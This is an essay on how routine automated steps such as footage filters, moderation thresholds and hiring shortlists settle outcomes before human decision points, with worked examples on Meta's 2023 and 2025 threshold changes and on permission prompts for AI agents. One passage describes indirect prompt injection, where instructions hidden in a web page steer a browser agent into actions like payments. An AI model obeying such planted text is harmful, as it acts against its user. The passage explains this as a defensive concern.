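# Ethically loaded choices inside routine autonomous subtasks

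## Subtasks, decision points and the oversight attached to them

Automated systems usually do a job in a series of smaller steps. Software that helps an air force find targets, a platform remove posts or a person book a flight works by collecting, filtering and sorting material, following objects over time, looking up records and writing summaries. Engineers usually treat these steps as technical. Human oversight usually comes later, when somebody approves a strike, takes down a post or confirms a payment. The value of that oversight depends on how much the earlier steps have already determined.

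In an invented case, an officer has to approve or refuse an air strike on a building that insurgents use as a command centre. She checks the file properly and finds that the imagery matches the address, two sources agree and the estimate of civilian harm is low. She approves the strike, which is the right decision on that file. But the building used to be a hospital, the insurgents left it some days ago, and patients have been moving back in. Drones filmed them arriving with bedding, but the software that sorts the footage passes on only weapons and military vehicles, so it left them out. The hospital part of this case is realistic. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes a command centre that may move out of a hospital within a week while local people return.

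The officer made no mistake at the step where the rules required a human. Whoever set up the filter had already made a choice that affected those patients, probably without thinking of it as a choice about patients.

### Terms

A subtask is an intermediate step, such as filtering the drone footage, that a system carries out and people usually treat as technical. The pipeline is the whole sequence from raw input to final outcome. A decision point is a step at which rules or design require a person to approve, refuse or choose. Decision-point oversight is human control exercised only at those steps.

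The more familiar phrase, "human in the loop", is less precise. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, in which the system keeps human input in the process "at some level", and dismisses it as too vague to mean much. The definition doesn't specify which step the human is involved in, which is what matters in the hospital case.

A choice is value-laden when facts alone cannot settle it, because it trades one person's interest, or one kind of error, against another. If the footage filter passes on more clips, analysts will miss fewer civilians but spend more of their day on empty clips. Engineers can measure how many clips of each kind get through at a given setting, but that doesn't settle how many analyst hours it is worth spending to avoid missing one family. Many subtasks, such as converting video from one format to another, contain no such choice, or only a trivial one, so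 the claim that a particular subtask contains one needs an argument.

A settled outcome is one that the reviewer at the decision point cannot change, or in practice almost never does. The moderator cannot remove a post that never reaches her. The officer had full power to refuse the strike but no reason to use it. Reviewers who have stopped looking also almost never change the outcome. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve an AI system's proposals as a formality, the system has more autonomy in practice than it was configured to have. It proposes collecting evidence on the approvals: how long they take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice harmless but materially wrong proposals that testers slip in. One can also test the subtask by doing it in another defensible way and counting how many final outcomes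 change.

### Four stages of automation

Human-factors engineers have had a vocabulary for part of this problem since 2000. Before that, the standard tool was a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank, which ranked a system by how much the computer did and how little was left to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, also asked what kind of work the machine takes over. They distinguished four stages:

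1. acquiring information, which includes sensing, collecting and filtering;
2. analysing it, for instance by recognising an object, predicting its path or combining several reports;
3. selecting a decision from the available options;
4. acting on that decision.

Each of the four stages can have its own level of automation, and these levels can differ sharply. For example, software can acquire and analyse all the information while a person makes every decision.

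*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a condition in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots in this condition responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and the study concluded, on performance grounds alone, that weapon release should stay with the pilot. This is decent evidence for keeping a person at the decision stage. However, the reported measures, tracking error and response time, describe how well the pilot worked alongside the machine. They don't show what happens when the computer has identified the wrong target.

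With such a profile, the sentence "a human makes the decision" is true but leaves out who assembled the options. Parasuraman and colleagues were aware of this, as they started from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In a 2020 piece for the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman grants that the four stages refine the old scale but thinks they keep its implication that full automation is the goal. He also objects that a single scale of levels can only represent cases where more automation means less human control.

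The stages are still a useful map, whatever one thinks of the goal. Their weakness here is the boundary between analysis and decision. Software that drops a clip as irrelevant is analysing footage, but it is also deciding that no person will consider what the clip shows. Navigation fits badly too, because a system selects a route and acts on it, yet most people would call this routine.

### Three pipelines

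The table lays three pipelines along the four stages.

| Pipeline | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Decision point | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting cycle | Drones, satellites and other sources supply data; software filters it | Analysts and software identify, track and propose targets | Commander approves or refuses the target | Forces strike and assess the result |
| Content moderation | Posts and user reports arrive | Classifier scores posts; queue puts them in order | Reviewer keeps or removes the post | Platform hides or deletes it |
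| AI agent | Agent reads files, web pages and records | Agent summarises, plans and picks the next action | User answers a permission prompt | Agent runs the command or makes the payment |

The targeting cycle is the military sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, selecting, striking and assessing a target. In NATO doctrine, a version of it ("find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess") is the execution part of a longer, six-phase process. Ekelhof, a legal researcher who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, describes the phases. The commander first sets objectives. Staff develop a list of targets, then match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units, which plan and carry out the attacks. In the last phase, the results are assessed.

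The targeting cycle has more than one decision point, and people with real expertise handle them. While staff develop the target list, they check whether the intelligence is correct and whether each target is lawful. A board with legal and political advisers then presents the targets to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

Ekelhof worries about the material these people work from. She reports one estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and militaries have been introducing automation into that work. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began with software to process drone video, and an early aim was for it to identify and label relevant activity. Debates about autonomous weapons mostly skip such tools because they carry no weapon and only "support" a human decision. Ekelhof argues that tools which affect what people see, or which targets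 reach the list, can be as influential as automated weapon release, and potentially more so. She leaves autonomous flight and navigation out of her analysis because people generally consider them less critical.

A moderation pipeline receives far more posts than any staff could read, so a program called a classifier scores each post on how likely it is to break a given rule. The platform sets score thresholds that determine what happens next. In a common arrangement, the system automatically removes posts above a high threshold, queues those in a middle band for human review, and leaves the rest up unless users report them. The reviewer has a genuine decision point, but only for posts that reach her through their scores or user reports.

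An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system with four components: the model, the environment it acts on, the user or institution that delegates authority to it, and a "harness", the surrounding software that handles memory, tools, credentials and approvals. On this account, decision points belong to the harness. The same model can request approval before every step or never, depending on how someone has configured the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three usual settings. The agent may pause before each potentially consequential action, act and then show the result before committing it, or run freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and request approval.

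A permission prompt is an agent's request for the user's approval before a particular action. In its manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and searches files without asking but asks before editing a file or running most shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. The sample prompt there contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a choice between yes, no and some broader permissions. It makes clear what the agent is about to do but doesn't list the files the agent read or passed over beforehand. The agent in Google's Chrome browser follows a similar pattern. 9to5Google reported that it asks before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones, and before signing in with a saved password, and that it tries to pause before payments, messages and other consequential steps.

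### The case for decision points

None of these designs is careless, because people cannot check everything and they check less well when asked to try. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy workload. For an agent working through a long task, approval of every action is inherently impossible.

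Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands were probably harmless, and a plan gives people more to have opinions about. Still, the gap is what one would expect if people review better when they are asked rarely and about something they care about. Anthropic has removed most of the prompts by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions have used a classifier that blocks risky actions unless users change the setting, though the company still advises users to review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

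If attention is scarce, it is best used just before an act that nobody can undo. An agent can rerun a bad search and lose only a few seconds, but it may be unable to reverse a payment, restore a deleted database or recall a missile. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* explains the confirmation prompts in the company's browser agent, released in 2025, by noting that the model may make mistakes that are hard to reverse. Google offers businesses a similar optional check for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which requires explicit confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions such as purchases and deletions, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*.

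A late check can also catch problems that no one foresaw. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to browser agents. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or a user review and the agent follows them. A user who sees an unexpected payment can refuse it without knowing about the hidden instructions. The same refusal would stop a payment caused by a misread price or a bug.

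Human approval also helps to settle who is responsible. When something goes badly wrong, victims, courts and employers can hold a named person who said yes to account much more easily than a dozen software components and their suppliers. Ekelhof finds that this reasoning contributes to the neglect of "supporting" tools, because people expect the human who takes the final decision to remain accountable and so rate the risk from a faulty tool as lower. But holding that person responsible is fair only if they had some control. At a forum recorded in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, used the term "moral crumple zone" for the driver who must supervise an automated car on a dull road, cannot realistically pay attention, and is blamed for the crash anyway. Zhu and Cai make a related point about agents, that having a takeover button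 available does not prove that a person has effective control.

Together, these are good reasons, and any alternative has to do at least as well on each of them with the same limited human attention. But they all assume that errors are visible in what reaches the reviewer, and a late check catches errors of every origin only if that is true. The unexpected payment is visible at that stage, but the patients going back into the hospital were not, and a more careful officer with the same file would have approved the same strike. An assessment of each subtask has to establish whether the value-laden choices made upstream are still visible at the decision point, early and clearly enough for a person to act on them. If they are not, it has to establish whether better review at that point could help or the oversight has to move to the subtask itself.

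## How a step that decides nothing can settle an outcome

A program that sorts drone footage has no authority to order a strike, and one that builds a review queue may have none to remove a post. Such steps can still determine the result in four main ways. They drop cases before anyone reviews them. They apply a threshold, which implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. They narrow the options a person chooses from. And they can leave the reviewer with so much less information than the system has that accepting its proposals is sensible.

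### Loss before review

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts in a day and 100 of them are harmful. A filter passes suspicious posts to a reviewer. Its recall, the share of harmful posts that it passes on, is 80%, and it also passes on 2% of the harmless posts. The reviewer therefore receives 278 posts, of which 80 are harmful and 198 are harmless. She catches 95% of the harmful posts she receives, so she removes 76.

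That leaves 24 harmful posts online. The reviewer overlooked four of them, and the other 20 never reached her. Better training, more time or a second check of her decisions could therefore remove at most four more. Raising the filter's recall to 90%, with her accuracy unchanged, would remove nine or ten more.

The filter passes on 80% of the harmful posts and the reviewer removes 95% of those, so the pipeline removes 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of them. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise that figure above 80%, because the reviewer never sees the posts the filter misses. Each additional filter that misses harmful posts lowers this limit. Three successive filters that each pass on 90% of the harmful posts they receive will together lose about 27% before review, although each filter seems adequate on its own.

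Raising the filter's recall usually means passing on more harmless posts too. If the filter can reach 90% only by passing on 5% of the harmless posts, the queue grows from 278 posts to 585. If the extra load then lowers the share of harmful posts the reviewer catches from 95% to 84%, the pipeline removes about 76 harmful posts, as before.

The loss is also hard to notice by checking the reviewer's work. A supervisor who samples the reviewer's queue will find that the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful posts in it. The 20 harmful posts that the filter discarded are scattered among 9,722 discarded posts, or roughly one in 486. Audits of discarded items therefore need either large samples or a good idea of where to look.

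Researchers who survey a literature face the same problem when they screen database search results to choose which records to read closely. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening results, some from people and some from large language models. Only 84 of the 316 records that proved eligible for the review passed screening in all nine sets. The other 232 were each rejected in at least one set, and seven of them passed in only one, in each case a human one. A review that relied on a set in which an eligible record was rejected would have left that record out, whatever the people at the later stage would have thought of it.

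These figures are incomplete because the researchers could confirm a record as eligible only if at least one of four original workflows had advanced it. Nobody knows how many eligible records all four dropped, so recall calculated from the 316 is an upper limit on those workflows' true recall.

### The values in a threshold

Where to set a score threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible errors is, and in a simple case one can derive the exact relationship.

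Let p be the probability that a post is harmful. Let c_w be the cost of wrongful action, here hiding a harmless post, and c_m the cost of a miss, here leaving a harmful one up. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform hides the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × c_m. Hiding is the cheaper choice when

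(1 − p)c_w < p × c_m.

Adding p × c_w to both sides gives c_w < p(c_w + c_m), and so the platform should act when

p > c_w/(c_w + c_m).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version, in which correct decisions can have costs and benefits too.

The formula also gives the cost ratio that would justify a given threshold. A threshold of 0.8 implies that hiding a harmless post is four times as bad as leaving a harmful one up (c_w = 4c_m). A threshold of 0.25 implies that leaving a harmful post up is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one (c_m = 3c_w). An engineer who leaves the setting alone still accepts a cost ratio. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms aim for maximum accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

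In one of his examples, a bank must approve or refuse card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. He assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and that refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these numbers, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. The bank would therefore refuse many large payments that are almost certainly honest.

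This is rational given the costs, but the $20 is only what a refusal costs the bank. A customer whose card fails at a hospital desk abroad might put the figure higher. The same problem arises with posts, since a wrongful removal mostly harms the author, while a missed post harms the people it attacks. Companies such as Meta have to weigh these harms against each other for every rule they enforce automatically.

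A threshold shows how its designers weighed the two kinds of error only if the score is an accurate probability, so that about 80% of the posts scoring 0.8 really are harmful. Many classifiers don't meet this condition. Elkan mentions that naive Bayesian classifiers, a common family, tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1. If only 60% of the posts scoring 0.8 are harmful, a threshold of 0.8 implies that flagging a harmless post is 1.5 times as bad as missing a harmful one, rather than 4 times as bad.

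It is also quite possible that nobody had a ratio in mind, and a manager may have moved the threshold until the queue fitted the available staff. In that case, the effect on authors and victims is the same as if she had chosen the ratio deliberately, but the company made the choice when it set the staffing budget, so anyone who wants to change the ratio should look there.

Such budgets look too small in some cases under the formula. When "acting" only means sending a post to a reviewer, acting wrongly wastes a minute of her time. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wasted minute, the filter should send her every post with a probability above 1%.

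### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner saw the same judgement in choosing a statistical significance level, where researchers decide how often they are willing to be wrong. Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term, inductive risk, for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

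Rudner was concerned with the end of an inquiry, when the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends his argument to earlier steps, which makes the paper more useful than Rudner's for pipelines. Its main case is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists then examined slides of the rats' livers and counted the tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results when deciding how much dioxin to allow in the environment.

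Pathologists have examined the slides from the female rats at least three times, with different results. The original reading was followed by one in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and one in 1990 at the paper industry's request. In 1990, seven experts used a new classification system meant to make things clearer, but they still disagreed about many growths and decided by majority vote. Treating every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which could harm public health, while treating them all as cancerous will make it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 reading.

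Counting tumours on slides is a very routine subtask, yet Douglas argues that in steps like this scientists take risks of error that never come up in public decision-making, because the officials who set the limits receive the counts and never have to weigh the borderline cases. Hiding from the pathologists which slides come from dosed animals guards against wishful reading, but it could not work fully here because livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

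The step after the counting had even larger effects. Toxicologists disagreed about whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. The Dow study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so seeing no effect at the lowest dose was consistent with both views. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about a hundred times higher than those that did not, such as the United States. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost around $3 million.

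### Would it be enough to report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956) gives the standard reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose that tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, forces one answer on both. Jeffrey concludes that she should report the probability instead of accepting either hypothesis, and let the doctor and the vet judge for themselves how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the notation above, the analyst supplies p, and whoever has to act supplies c_w and c_m.

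This is mostly good advice for designing decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person formally decides. A reviewer who sees "30% likely to be harmful" beside a post can weigh the risk of a false positive against that of a false negative herself. With only a red flag, she has to rely on someone else's weighing.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can simply report probabilities. He wrote that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

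In that form the dispute can continue without progress, but the rat livers make Rudner's side of it more concrete. Any probability that dioxin causes cancer at a given dose depends partly on the tumour counts, which depend on how the pathologists classified borderline growths. The same kind of judgement affects content classifiers trained on examples labelled by people. The number that reaches the reviewer already reflects some weighing of errors, which she cannot remove.

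Later philosophers have mostly tried to repair Rudner's argument rather than defend every step of it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right about the original version. She then rebuilds it for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that, for practical reasons, these scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) replies to a defence of value-free risk assessment. It concedes that the defence defeats some formulations of the argument but maintains that inquiry involves trade-offs which no formal method can resolve.

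Jeffrey's proposal has a simpler problem when applied to filters, so that debate can stay open here. His analyst reports a probability to somebody, but when a filter discards a post with a probability of 0.2, nobody sees the number. To follow his advice, the platform would have to give the reviewer all 10,000 posts with their scores. At a minute per post, that would take her about 167 hours, compared with less than five for the 278. She would presumably start with the highest scores and stop when she ran out of time, and the score where she stopped would be a threshold.

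Jeffrey allowed an alternative, in which the scientist decides separately about the hypothesis for each use. A platform can do something similar by setting one threshold for threats against children and another for spam. This improves on a single threshold, but whoever sets the two thresholds is still weighing errors on other people's behalf, as Rudner argued. Reporting probabilities leaves the choice to the reviewer only if she sees every case.

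### Control of the options

Each of the filter's decisions so far has had a right answer, because a post was either harmful or not. A step can also settle an outcome without getting such an answer wrong.

A hiring manager with 200 applicants might use software that ranks them and gives her the top five. All five are well qualified, and she interviews them and hires whomever she likes. The ranking rewards uninterrupted years in the profession, and one applicant, who spent four years caring for a parent, comes 31st. The manager would have preferred her to all five and has full authority to hire her, but never learns that she applied. Rejecting the shortlist wouldn't help much, since the software would supply the next five names from the same ranking. The manager would have to reject six lists before this applicant appeared.

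The shortlist matters less the more closely the software's ranking agrees with the manager's. If the two agree perfectly, her favourite is always on the list, and the software has saved her from reading 195 applications. If they are unrelated, her favourite is among the five only 2.5% of the time.

Political scientists debated a similar issue in the 1960s. Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven by looking at who got their way when officials made important decisions. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that this method captures only half of the subject, because people also exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep certain issues from coming up for decision. When this succeeds completely, researchers have no decision on a specific issue to study. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they named the practice "nondecision-making" and defined it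 as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues.

They also thought a group could dominate without knowing it, because nobody had ever seriously challenged its position. That describes the hiring software quite well, since its designers probably never thought about carers.

The analogy is imperfect because Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition of a power relationship requires a conflict of interests or values and a threat of sanctions, and a ranking program involves no such threat. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) also criticises their concept for failing to separate covert control from the general bias of an institution. How the company should respond depends on that distinction. If somebody tuned the ranking to exclude carers, the company has to deal with that person. If the ranking came with the product, someone needs to examine a setting that nobody at the company chose. The result for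 the applicant in 31st place is the same in both cases. The methodological part of the argument does apply to software, since a record of the choices people made will not show which choices they never got to make.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) applies the point to research teams that include AI. An actor that controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives the others see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. Under this framework, human approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. The hiring manager may well be able to do all of this, but nothing on the shortlist gives her a reason to ask for the 31st file.

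### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss has formal authority, but a subordinate with better information can have real authority.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate consider several possible projects, which all look alike at the outset. At least one is bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both investigate, and the superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, while the subordinate has probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because overruling him would mean guessing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

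The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, in (1 − E)e of cases. If a busy superior has E = 0.1 and a well-informed subordinate has e = 0.9, the subordinate decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, even though the superior keeps the right to overrule him. The superior decides in 10% of cases, and in the remaining 9% there is no project.

Her approvals in those 81% of cases are not negligent, and they may not even be costly. Let B be the value to her of her own favourite project, and let α, which the model calls a congruence parameter, be the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

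E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

With α = 0.9 this comes to 0.83B, so she loses little by leaving most of the decisions to him. With α = 0.3 it falls to 0.34B, even though she approves the same number of proposals. An approval rate by itself is therefore weak evidence of whether the reviewer is getting what she would have wanted. In the model, her attention is also worth most where their interests diverge. An extra percentage point of E gains her 0.0019B in the first case and 0.0073B in the second.

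Several ordinary conditions lower E. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each. Urgency also lowers E, because waiting for more information delays the project. Aghion and Tirole show that when a project will soon be obsolete, the superior investigates only briefly and is more likely to rubber-stamp the proposal.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers retain formal sign-off. But software has no career to advance, so for a filter or a planner, α has to stand for how well its built-in choices match those the reviewer would have made.

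In the model, a superior also counts as informed only if she knows the value of every project, including those her subordinate didn't propose. The officer in the hospital case read her file carefully, but everything in it had passed through the footage filter, so in the model's terms she was uninformed about the returning patients. A reviewer in her position may be worse off than the model's uninformed superior, who at least knows that she is uninformed.

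Another difference favours more checking. In the model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into investigating, which is a reason to supervise less closely. Inspection doesn't make a filter less thorough, so this reason mostly disappears, though the inspector's time still costs money.

Formal authority can also give an uninformed superior some control. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which some of the proposals that look serious would harm her, and the subordinate can prove which ones. She can then withhold approval until he has ruled out the harmful ones. Similarly, a commander could refuse any strike unless its file includes a check of unfiltered footage for who has entered the building in the past two days. This would have worked in the hospital case, but only if the commander had anticipated that civilians might return.

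### Outcome sensitivity

None of this proves that a particular subtask settles an outcome. The test mentioned earlier measures whether it does by redoing the subtask in another defensible way and keeping the same reviewer. Outcome sensitivity is the share of cases whose final outcome then changes.

To measure how much a subtask affects outcomes, a tester stores the raw input, including everything the pipeline normally discards. She runs the pipeline, changes one subtask, runs it again on the same input and counts the cases that end differently. Running the unchanged pipeline twice also helps, because human reviewers are inconsistent. If a reviewer reverses herself on 3% of posts when she sees them a second time, a 3% difference between two filters could be due to that inconsistency alone.

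A second filter for the same 10,000 posts could also have 80% recall but miss a completely different set of 20 harmful posts. The reviewer would again remove 76 harmful posts, but each filter would let her remove 19 that the other hides from her. Switching filters would therefore change the outcome for 38 harmful posts, even though the two are equally good by the usual measures. Leaving aside harmless posts she removes by mistake, outcome sensitivity is 38% among harmful posts but only 0.38% among all posts, so anyone who reports this figure should state which cases it covers.

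The alternative has to be "defensible", or the test would be trivial. A filter that forwards nothing would change every removal, but nobody would defend it. The alternative should be one that a competent person could have chosen, for reasons given before seeing the results. The three readings of the dioxin slides come close to this standard, as do neighbouring thresholds that each have serious advocates. A tester can also cheat by trying only settings so similar that the outcome could not change.

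Counting how often reviewers overrule the system is easier than measuring outcome sensitivity, and Aghion and Tirole suggest something similar for measuring real authority in firms. They add that one has to correct for subordinates who don't propose what they expect the boss to refuse. In a pipeline, the count has a bigger gap because it leaves out cases that never reach reviewers, which outcome sensitivity includes.

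Often the subtask doesn't settle the outcome. A filter may miss a post that the reviewer still sees because users report it. If nearly all posts score either below 0.1 or above 0.9, moving the threshold from 0.25 to 0.8 changes almost nothing, however much the two settings differ in principle. A reviewer with access to the raw material and time to look at it may also correct what the earlier step did.

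A high figure doesn't always mean the choice is value-laden either. Two equally good ways of breaking ties between identical spare parts may send different parts to the customer, but no one has any reason to care. Douglas similarly argues that values have little role in science where the chance of error is negligible or where a mistake would affect nothing outside the research. Her example of the second case is work on the coherence of atom beams.

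## Filtering and the cases no reviewer sees

Content moderation is the best-documented large case of a filter determining outcomes. Most of the evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its Oversight Board, an independent panel that rules on users' appeals, regularly asks how the company's software works and publishes the answers.

### From upload to outcome

When a user uploads a photo, software can convert it into a string of data called a hash and compare it with the hashes of pictures that Meta has already judged. Meta stores these hashes in what it calls Media Matching Service banks. The company explained in the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that each bank serves a particular rule, such as the one on criminal organisations. Depending on how Meta has programmed the bank, a match can lead to deletion, a warning screen or, for pictures that reviewers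 have cleared, no action. A bank can check new uploads only or search older posts as well. CDT (2022), a digital-rights group, notes that Meta also takes part in a shared industry database of hashes, so companies can share their judgements, presumably including mistaken ones.

A photo that matches nothing still goes to Meta's classifiers. They consider the probability of a violation and can also take into account how severe it would be and how fast the post is spreading, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Thresholds then determine whether the software removes the photo, reduces its distribution, sends it to a human reviewer or does nothing. With reduced distribution, the photo stays up but fewer people see it, for instance because Instagram stops recommending it.

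Items reach a decision point only through the review queue, and software now removes items from that queue too. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), large language models take posts out of review queues when there is high confidence that the posts break no rule. A user's report therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the post. AI may also review the posts that stay in the queue. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review.

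### The thresholds of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment when its software was at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. According to the original *Wall Street Journal* report, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments*, by Schechner and colleagues (2023), Meta lowered this threshold in two steps. It cut the threshold to 40% across part of the Middle East, then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone when hateful comments kept coming from there. People sometimes describe this as a single cut to 25%. Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the newspaper's figures for both steps in a letter to Meta that December.

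If the scores are calibrated, that is, accurate as probabilities, the threshold formula gives the cost ratio behind each setting.

| Threshold | Where it applied | Implied judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal setting | Hiding a harmless comment is 4 times as bad as leaving a hateful one up |
| 40% | Part of the Middle East | Leaving a hateful comment up is 1.5 times as bad as hiding a harmless one |
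| 25% | Palestinian territories | Leaving a hateful comment up is 3 times as bad as hiding a harmless one |

For Palestinian users, the weight given to a missed hateful comment relative to a wrongly hidden one rose twelvefold. The first threshold cut multiplied it by six for Palestinians and their neighbours, and the second doubled it again for Palestinians alone. Instagram would have hidden 100 comments scoring 30% if they came from Ramallah and none of them if they came from Haifa, although 70 of the 100 would break no rule.

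The first cut is fairly easy to defend, because incitement is more dangerous during a war and comments in the region had increased five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. The second is harder to defend. Ynetnews reports Meta's explanation that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match the results elsewhere. But if the scores are calibrated, a 40% threshold already hides more comments in a region where more are hateful. A comment with a score of 30% is no more likely to be hateful there than anywhere else.

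The explanation is more plausible if the scores were not calibrated. Perhaps the software underrated hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic, so that a score of 25% corresponded to a true probability of 40%. Then the second cut would only have corrected a measurement error. Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools struggled with the dialect, but such tools can just as easily overrate harmless comments. Settling this would take a sample of comments labelled by competent speakers.

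Meta may also have wanted readers in every region to see about the same amount of hate. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes a person's chance of having a harmless comment hidden depend on what other people nearby are writing. Some of Meta's employees objected in an internal forum, where one wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed". They could object because they knew about the setting, while a reviewer working through a queue would have had no occasion to object.

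Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts outright. According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the change applied to hate speech, incitement and bullying in content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. Meta accepted more wrongful removals to miss fewer violating posts, and gave safety as its reason. The measures were temporary, but Meta had not restored the old thresholds as of 11 December 2023.

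The number of lawful posts these settings removed is difficult to estimate. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it called censorship on Meta's platforms, but warned that they were not necessarily representative. Even in a well-documented case, it can be unclear whether the settings caused the removal. In the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* case, Meta's software removed a video of injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike at or near the hospital in Gaza. The user's appeal was then rejected because the classifier had "a high confidence level". No person reviewed either decision. With a score that high, the software might well have removed the video under the normal threshold too. A person could have seen that the caption condemned the attack, and Meta later agreed that the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen. According to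 the Board, the software did not seem able to apply such a screen based on context.

### The reversal of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised filters that would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Software would keep searching for illegal and very serious violations, but for milder ones the company would rely more on user reports. Meta also relaxed some of its rules, including those on hate speech. Because "much higher" is not a number, the formula shows only that Meta now gave wrongful removals more weight relative to misses.

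Meta estimated that one or two of every ten items it removed in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake. It was removing millions of items a day, so the estimate implies at least 200,000 mistakes daily. In the United States, Meta halved its mistakes by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%. Some of the reduction came from switching off or improving inaccurate systems, which is progress however one weighs the values involved.

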